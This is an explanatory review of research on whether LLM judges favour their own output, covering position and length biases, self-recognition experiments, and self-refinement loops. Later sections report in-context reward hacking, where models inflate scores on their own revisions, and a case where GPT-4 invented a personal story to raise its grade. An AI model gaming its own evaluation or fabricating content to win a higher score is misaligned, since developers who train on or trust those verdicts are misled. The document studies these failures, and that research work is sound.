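# Do LLM judges favor their own output, and does the bias grow in feedback loops?

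## What an LLM judge is, and the first biases measured in 2023

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Usually another model wrote the answer. Developers adopted the method in 2023 because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures only count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Those measures help little with a task like writing a travel post about Hawaii, where many different posts would be good. Developers can adapt a judge to a new task by changing only the prompt.

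Researchers have since asked whether these judges show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output above others' output of equal quality. People now use the verdicts to revise texts and train models, so researchers have also asked whether a small bias in one round could grow in the next.

### How a judge works and where its verdicts go

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge. In pairwise comparison, the model reads a question and two answers labeled A and B, writes a short explanation and ends with A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a score from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt and can be combined with either of the other methods. Pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale as the number of models grows, since six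 models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

An LLM judge's verdicts are used in benchmarks, self-refinement and training. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, use the verdicts to rank them. In self-refinement, the same model writes, criticizes and rewrites a text, with no change to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Training changes the weights, using the verdicts as AI feedback, which means scores, choices or critiques from a model instead of from people. The main training methods use this feedback differently.

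- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers piece by piece. A judge can decide which examples go into the set.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of answers with one marked as better. It makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the model as an anchor against drifting too far. A judge can supply the marks.
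- In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-reward answers become more likely. The reward can come from a judge directly, or from a reward model, a separate network that has learned to predict a judge's or a person's choices.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, listed benchmarks, reward modeling and self-refinement among the settings where self-evaluation had already proved useful. A judge's errors can affect all of these uses. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), researchers used LLM judges to rank several answers per prompt twice, once with the order inside the grading prompt fixed and once with it balanced. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge they tested, a different answer ranked first in 21–38% of cases, so a developer who keeps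 only the top answer for training would have kept a different one in those cases.

### Eighty questions and three thousand votes

Zheng and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could replace human judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Six models answered them: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, and the smaller open models Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The team also used another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website they ran where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for one.

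The main result was that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, the same level as between two people. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which together make up about a third of the comparisons. With everything counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random voting would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore matches the level of human agreement either way, but "over 80%" describes only the comparisons in which both sides had a clear favorite. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

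The figure has hardly changed since. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, and the best matched about 85% of MT-Bench's untied human labels. Better judges cannot score much higher on a test where people disagree this often. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers, the same 21 judges' scores varied widely.

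### Position and length

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, with some randomness, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders.

Verbosity bias is the tendency to favor longer answers regardless of quality. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased copy before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

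| Judge | Same verdict after swapping | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer | Failed the padded-list test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |

The prompt had told the judges to ignore order, length and the assistants' names. Some of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a bias toward the label "Assistant A". When the labels were changed, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it tended to favor the second answer instead.

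The position test is deliberately hard, and people would also struggle to choose between some of the answers. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 98.8% of the time. That fell to 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was closer in quality. Verdicts stayed the same in 86% of math and coding comparisons but only 36% of humanities comparisons. Consistency in math did not mean accuracy, however, because GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math problems that it could solve when asked separately.

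The padded-list test used only 23 answers, so 91.3% means 21 failures and 8.7% means two. That gap is still hard to attribute to chance. The judges rated two identical answers as a tie, so the padding itself caused the failures.

### What the 2023 test of self-preference found

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", by comparing each model's win rate under each judge with its win rate under human votes, without running a separate experiment. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it was the judge. The researchers did not specify whether these figures are percentage points. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also rated some other models higher than people did. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their "study cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement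 bias."

Some later work treats these numbers as an established level of bias. *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025), on AI-written study support, found that GPT-4-Turbo chose its own texts over those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro about 76% of the time. The paper described this as exceeding "previously reported averages for GPT-4", citing Zheng and colleagues. But Zheng and colleagues had reported a gap between one judge and a group of voters, and had declined to call it a bias. The 76% win rate does not establish bias either, since GPT-4-Turbo may simply have written better texts.

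The 2023 paper acknowledged that its comparison was weak, partly because it had little data. It covered six models and 80 questions, the differences were small, and the human judgments used for comparison were noisy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) names it among early studies that covered only a few pairings of judge and judged model.

A deeper problem is that a gap between a judge and human voters can have several causes. Suppose GPT-4 gives more weight to detail than graduate students do, and also writes detailed answers. Its win rate rises when it is the judge, but an equally detailed answer from any other model would gain just as much. To separate a preference for detail from a preference for its own output, one could rewrite a GPT-4 answer in another model's style, keep the quality the same, and see whether the verdict changed. Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to change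 the style without changing the quality. Later experiments found partial ways around this.

### Remedies, and where the two older biases stand in 2026

Zheng and colleagues' remedies for the other faults worked better. To counter position bias, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. A cheaper method is to assign the order at random, so that the errors cancel over many comparisons. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, at four times the cost, but left its agreement with people about the same. For GPT-3.5, the examples mostly shifted the bias from the first answer to the second.

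Reference answers reduced errors in grading math the most. GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written earlier, without seeing the two answers.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine such methods on five judges from 2024 and 2025, and called position bias "negligible" based on a test that gave the judges two identical answers. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had already called a tie on identical answers in 2023, so the result is weak evidence of progress since the 65.0% figure. Soumik's own MT-Bench data suggest that the bias is not negligible. Running each comparison in both orders, and recording a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted, added roughly 8 to 18 percentage points of ties, depending on the judge.

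Whether those extra ties help depends on the dataset. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, 24% of the human labels were ties, and swapping slightly raised all five judges' agreement with people, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a set of trick questions where one answer is clearly better, swapping discarded correct verdicts, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. The best result on MT-Bench came from combining swapping with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 71.0%.

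Direct swap tests give a better measure of current position bias. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed MT-Bench verdicts in 9.9% of cases on average across 17 judges, with 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.4% for GPT-5.4. Judges have probably improved since 2023, but it is unclear by how much. Norman and colleagues used pairs of answers from different models, often of unequal strength, whereas the 2023 test in which GPT-4 failed to keep 35% of its verdicts used pairs of very similar answers.

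Judges still show position bias on closely matched pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges from 2024 and 2025 choose between summaries of equal length, with no option to call a tie. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped when the summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favored the summary next to the source article, so moving the article could shift their preference from the first summary to the second. *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising inside chatbot answers, reports an average swap error of 31.4% for eight judges. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that teachers had already ranked by difficulty, position bias appeared mostly on pairs close together in the ranking.

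A judge's position bias can also vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small position bias on MT-Bench in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but it strongly favored the second answer on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had hardly any bias. This matters for training on AI feedback, which often compares two samples from a single model, much as the 2023 position test did. Some developers now reward judges in training for giving the same verdict in both orders, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

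Recent findings on verbosity seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, but warned that they used only one grading prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, and 57% after they forced all summaries to a set length. Neither figure measures bias alone, because a longer text may also be better.

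Soumik came closer to the padded-list design, using 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the shorter answer) to +1 (always choosing the longer), Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. By 2025, then, only some judges still favored longer answers, so anyone who relies on a particular judge has to test that one.

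Formatting affected most of these judges more than length did. Four of the five preferred content with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators who saw a sample of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A judge with this preference that also writes in headings and bullet points would favor its own answers over plainer ones just because of their layout, and a win-rate comparison like the one from 2023 would count that as self-preference.

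## Do judges favor text because they wrote it?

The 2023 chatbot study could not show whether GPT-4 favored its own answers because it wrote them or because it favored the kind of answer it tends to write. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed self-recognition as a cause in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other models or people. If they are right, authorship itself drives the bias, and the bias should grow as models get better at recognizing their own output.

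### Recognition and preference on news summaries

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 summarized the same articles. Each model then read an article with two summaries, one of them its own. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the model had written. The researchers scored each choice by the probability the model gave it, averaged over both orders of the summaries. Averaging mattered a great deal because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Llama 2's scores therefore mostly reflect small differences in confidence.

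GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could do so only when the other summary came from a person. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers argued, without relying on human ratings, that this was bias. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged by quality alone, the scores each gave its own summaries against the other's would add up to 100%. The totals were higher, so on some articles both models preferred their own summary. But the same would happen if the two models had different tastes and each wrote to its own.

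To change self-recognition directly, the team next fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify each model's own summaries. They trained on summaries of 500 articles, and accuracy on the other 500 articles rose above 90%. Training on one dataset also improved recognition on the other. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, although the training included no questions about which summary was better.

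To check whether any fine-tuning would have shifted the preferences, the researchers trained control models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer "1" every time or at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, whatever their training task. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those from the fine-tuned versions, which suggests that the fine-tuned models did not favor their own summaries because training had improved their writing.

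In a last test, which used only the prompt, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as theirs. On CNN/DailyMail the swap made no clear difference, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect either.

Panickssery and colleagues still did not claim that recognition causes the preference. Their control tasks could rule out only the explanations they tested, and they knew of no tool that could trace the cause inside a model. It is also hard to decide what counts as a rival explanation. If a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, training it to notice length will raise both recognition and self-preference. Wordiness could then be a confounder or simply the way recognition works. The experiment also had no independent judgment of which summary in each pair was better.

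### When the judge's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers: math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct to distinguish justified from harmful self-preference.

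Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When they chose their own answers on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time and a 70B Llama model was right 95.2% of the time. On the other two tasks, these models were right between 81% and 89% of the time. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately.

Harmful self-preference means choosing one's own answer when the other answer is better. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. These rates are consistent with the 96.6% because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs and wrong in four. If it chooses itself in all 96 and in three of the four, it is right 97% of the times it chose itself, but it has missed three of its four mistakes. A developer who uses such a judge on questions near the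 limit of its ability will encounter many more of those mistakes.

### Replacing the judge's answer with someone else's

Even 86% does not show that authorship matters. A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to spot the right answer, and may find anyone's wrong answer just as convincing as its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

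1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one by another model that also loses to this rival, and leave the rival's answer as it is.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over all such questions.

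If a judge votes for its own inferior answers 60% of the time and for the substitutes 55%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, including the two above, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table gives some of their results. AlpacaEval is a set of everyday requests to a chatbot.

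| Judge | Task | Cases | Votes for its own inferior answer | Difference after the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 114 | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 173 | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 2,261 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
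| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |

On the news summaries, the effect turned negative. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior CNN/DailyMail summaries about half the time, but for other models' inferior summaries about two-thirds of the time. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because each group has just 59 to 173 cases and GPT-5 decided which summary was "truly" better. If GPT-5 favors the style of GPT models, the GPT-4 summaries it still rejected may have been unusually poor, and that alone could make the difference negative. The control also requires only that both answers lose to the rival, so one may be worse than the other. The safest conclusion is that the 2024 summaries no longer give good evidence of self-preference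 in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as released. The rerun did not cover the fine-tuned models whose results formed the straight line.

The control is more reliable on math and knowledge questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but noisier.

On AlpacaEval, larger Qwen models had lower raw rates but more bias left after the control. Anyone who chose the judge with the lowest raw rate would therefore have picked the one with the most remaining bias. The largest Qwen model also had about 20 points of bias left on MATH500 and MMLU, though the MATH500 figure comes from only 20 cases.

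The control also casts doubt on step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Chen and colleagues had found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the control applied, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges favored their own output more when they reasoned first.

### Judging a selection instead of a text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on selections that contained none of their own wording. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, and repeated this 30 times. Each element was a one-sentence description of an event, style, character or setting. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Even without the models'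 own wording, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. In the basic version with all ten judges, self-preference was small but statistically significant, at 0.18 points. It disappeared when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put more than 80% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. It was also no longer significant with all ten judges when the statistical model allowed the effect to vary by judge. The effect varied widely, so the average could be near zero even if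 some judges favor themselves and others do the reverse.

Labels had a clearer effect. The team paired one of each judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about the same without knowing who made either. They told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Scores averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the "another" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. In a follow-up with research proposals, that label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

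### Bias that survives the controls

Some judges still favor themselves on ordinary text, even with a strict grading scheme. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges grade outputs against lists of yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as an instruction to use no commas or a test that a piece of code must pass. They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as passed when the output had failed it. They divided that rate for the judge's own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

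On simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were significantly so. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, GPT-oss-120B's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so its error rate on other models' code was probably very low, which inflates the ratio. To test whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to spot, the researchers grouped problems by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

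This control is looser than the one Roytburg and colleagues used. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write code based on the misreading and later approve that code for the same reason. Grouping problems by their difficulty for all judges does not control for misreadings that only GPT-5 makes. For a developer who trains on the verdicts, the damage is the same whether GPT-5 approves bad code because it wrote it or because it misreads the problem again.

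The bias can also affect published scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five other judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was nearly 11 points. The two Llama 4 judges showed no self-preference there.

Two studies from September 2026 compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favored their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for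 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model does not appear biased just because it writes well. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but outside judges also ranked that answer first, and the model's measured bias was only 0.97 positions. Like the 2023 comparison, the method cannot separate self-preference from a judge's general taste. The planned review by physicians is also unfinished, so it is not yet known whether a judge or the seven outside judges ranked the judge's own answer more accurately.

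Judges also favor their own model family, meaning other models in the same developer's series. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded its own text. Each family's answers got more support from the related judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The study used this comparison because comparing a judge's support for its relatives with its support for all other models makes strong families look biased and weak ones look fair. The effect remained when human verdicts on a subset of the answers were added, though the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labeled.

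Not every judge favors its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired answers of nearly equal quality, as scored by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared how consistently each of 20 models chose its own answer with how consistently it chose between two answers by others. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored others' answers most strongly, yet it had favored its own code in the rubric study, so a judge's self-preference on one task is a poor guide to its behavior on another.

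### Recognition, familiarity or uncertainty

Uncertainty explains much of the raw effect. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly a judge split its probability between two answers on questions it had got wrong. A judge that was unsure about its own answer was usually just as unsure about the substitute (correlation 0.85). But uncertainty cannot easily explain the effect that remains after the substitution, because the question is equally hard in both comparisons.

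Self-recognition fits the 2024 fine-tuning results and the effect of labels. It also fits a finding by Pombal and colleagues that judges favored themselves more in direct comparisons than when they graded one output at a time, since recognition is easier with two texts side by side. The strongest evidence against it is in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models to name the author of a text from a list of all ten. They were right 10–11% of the time, which is about chance. On texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named GPT or Claude models, and only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In a simpler test that asked models whether they had written a text, most would have done better by always answering no.

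However, these models saw one text at a time, and recognition had also been much weaker on single texts in 2024. A model might also react to its own style without being able to name the author. Explicit names seem to matter little on medical answers. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. This seems at odds with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. Perhaps the words "your own" affect a judge more than a model name in a list of eight, but neither study tested this.

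A third possible explanation is familiarity, since judges may favor wording to which they assign a high probability. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave text from their own model family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) that they gave other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61%, though a significant effect remained. The researchers present the reduction as descriptive, not as proof of cause. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability; self-preference was more closely associated with self-recognition and output length.

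Familiarity would also explain why the bias shows up on medical answers but largely disappears when judges rate selections of ready-made sentences. But familiarity and recognition may not be competing explanations, because a model could recognize its own text by how predictable the text is to it. Panickssery and colleagues suggested paraphrasing a model's text to block recognition and then measuring the model's preference again. This test needs a judge that has a real bias to begin with. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to a paraphrasing study on reading comprehension, only one of the three judges, Llama 4 Scout, had any self-preference left for paraphrasing to remove.

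## When a model revises its work to satisfy its own judgment

Researchers still dispute how much a judge favors its own output in a single verdict. Even a small error could matter more in self-refinement, because whatever the judge wrongly rewards can build up over repeated rounds. In-context reward hacking occurs when the judge's scores rise during this loop while human-judged quality stalls or falls. The older term "reward hacking" means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, and "in-context" means that only the text in the prompt changes, not the model's weights.

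### Five rounds of revision on college essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played two roles, each with its own prompt. As the judge, it scored the essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. As the author, it rewrote the essay using the scores and suggestions. The new version then went back to the judge, and the cycle ran for five rounds whether or not the score improved.

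The researchers also let the author and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 essays in each setting, producing 92 series of revisions per model. Three people with a background in the humanities graded each essay on the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which stalled and fell in the last round. For grammar, however, both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising by the end.

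Two of the essay series show what kinds of revision the judge rewarded. In one, GPT-3.5 revised an essay about leading a school choral speaking team, which the judge had scored 7 for depth, with feedback that it needed more reflection on the wider meaning of the experience. GPT-3.5 reworded the opening and added two general sentences about trust and inspiring others, and the depth score rose to 9. In the other series, the feedback was that an essay about happiness needed personal examples. GPT-4 made up a story about a hard semester "during my college years", although the essay had begun as a college application, and the depth score again rose from 7 to 9.

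Feedback loops can also cause harm that the score was not meant to measure. Pan and colleagues describe a study from the same year, by Alexander Pan and others, in which tweets became more toxic as a model revised them for engagement.

### Shared history or shared authorship?

Two controls help explain the rise in GPT-3.5's scores. In the first, the researchers gave the same model the essays and the rubric but not the conversation history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The model was still grading its own output, so authorship alone cannot explain the inflated scores.

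The second control compared the four history settings. When author and judge saw the same amount of history, the gap between judge and human graders was clear with one earlier round in view and larger with three. When they saw different amounts, the gap was not statistically significant. Shared context therefore mattered more than authorship alone. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the comparison could have missed a smaller gap. The author and judge were also always the same model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether shared history would mislead a judge from another developer.

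Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge misread the rubric in the same way. The author drifts toward text that looks good to the model but not to people, and the judge overrates that text. The first control complicates this account, because a judge with the same weights and rubric was not misled when it saw one essay at a time. The misreading must therefore depend on the history. Perhaps a judge that can see its own earlier suggestions gives higher scores to essays that follow them, as may have happened with the two added sentences about leadership. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a shared misreading.

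Later work supports the view that context affects verdicts. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models, up to GPT-5, often rated the same output more favorably when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when it appeared in a new conversation. Telling the models who wrote the output made little difference.

Seeing an earlier score can also affect a judge's grades. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random "prior score" below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models scored the unchanged texts lower in this condition, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the scores fell, this effect does not explain the rising essay scores.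 The study did not test high prior scores.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small contrary result. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, and a model caught them about equally well in a fresh session and in the session that had produced the text. The test measured error-finding rather than scoring, and Song could not verify some of the session records.

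### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a growing gap even though the models saw only their latest output or feedback at each step. Six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, revised their own work on three tasks: translating into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing text that had to include about 30 given words, and solving math problems. A model kept a revision only if it gave the new text a higher score.

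The researchers defined bias as the model's score minus the true quality, averaged over the examples. A program could check whether all the words appeared in the writing task and whether the answer was right in math. For translation they mostly used BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, and converted its results to a human grading scale. That scale runs from −25 to 0, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

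Bias grew on all three tasks, although some of the revision helped. On the writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all the required words rose from about 2% at first to about 20% by the fifth round, but the model's own estimate of its success rose much faster.

To check the translation results, one graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before the first revision and after the tenth.

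| Model | Human score before | Human score after | Model's own score before | Model's own score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, almost entirely because it scored its own output higher. GPT-3.5's bias rose less, from 19.6 to 21.9 points, but the scores it gave its own output had started so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise.

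In one example, a Yoruba speaker says that some four-month-old mice used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation was about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human grader scored it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it still described four rats that had developed diabetes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its translation 0, a perfect score.

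GPT-4 was able to improve the translation once it received accurate feedback. Xu and colleagues repeated the process with a separate program that could see the reference translation. It told GPT-4 where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. After two revisions, the translation described the mice as four months old and no longer diabetic, and the human score had risen to −1.

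### How much of the rise comes from keeping the best score?

The rule for keeping revisions makes the growth in bias harder to interpret. Suppose a judge has no bias but randomly scores some versions too high and others too low. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep one that the judge overrated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case where a system scores several candidates once each and picks the best:

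expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. The last term, κ, is the expected highest value when you make one random draw per candidate from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose an unbiased judge scores an original translation and ten revisions, all of equal quality, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then h² is 0 and κ for 11 candidates is about 1.59, so the best score will on average be about 3.2 points too high, even though the judge hasn't changed during the loop.

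GPT-4's own score rose by 6.4 points. Selection alone would produce that rise if the scoring errors had a standard deviation of about 4, which is plausible on a scale where missing one major translation error changes the score by 5. In the Yoruba example, GPT-4 took 10 points off one version and none off the next, though the two were almost the same. But a judge may make the same mistake on similar translations, which would weaken the effect of selection.

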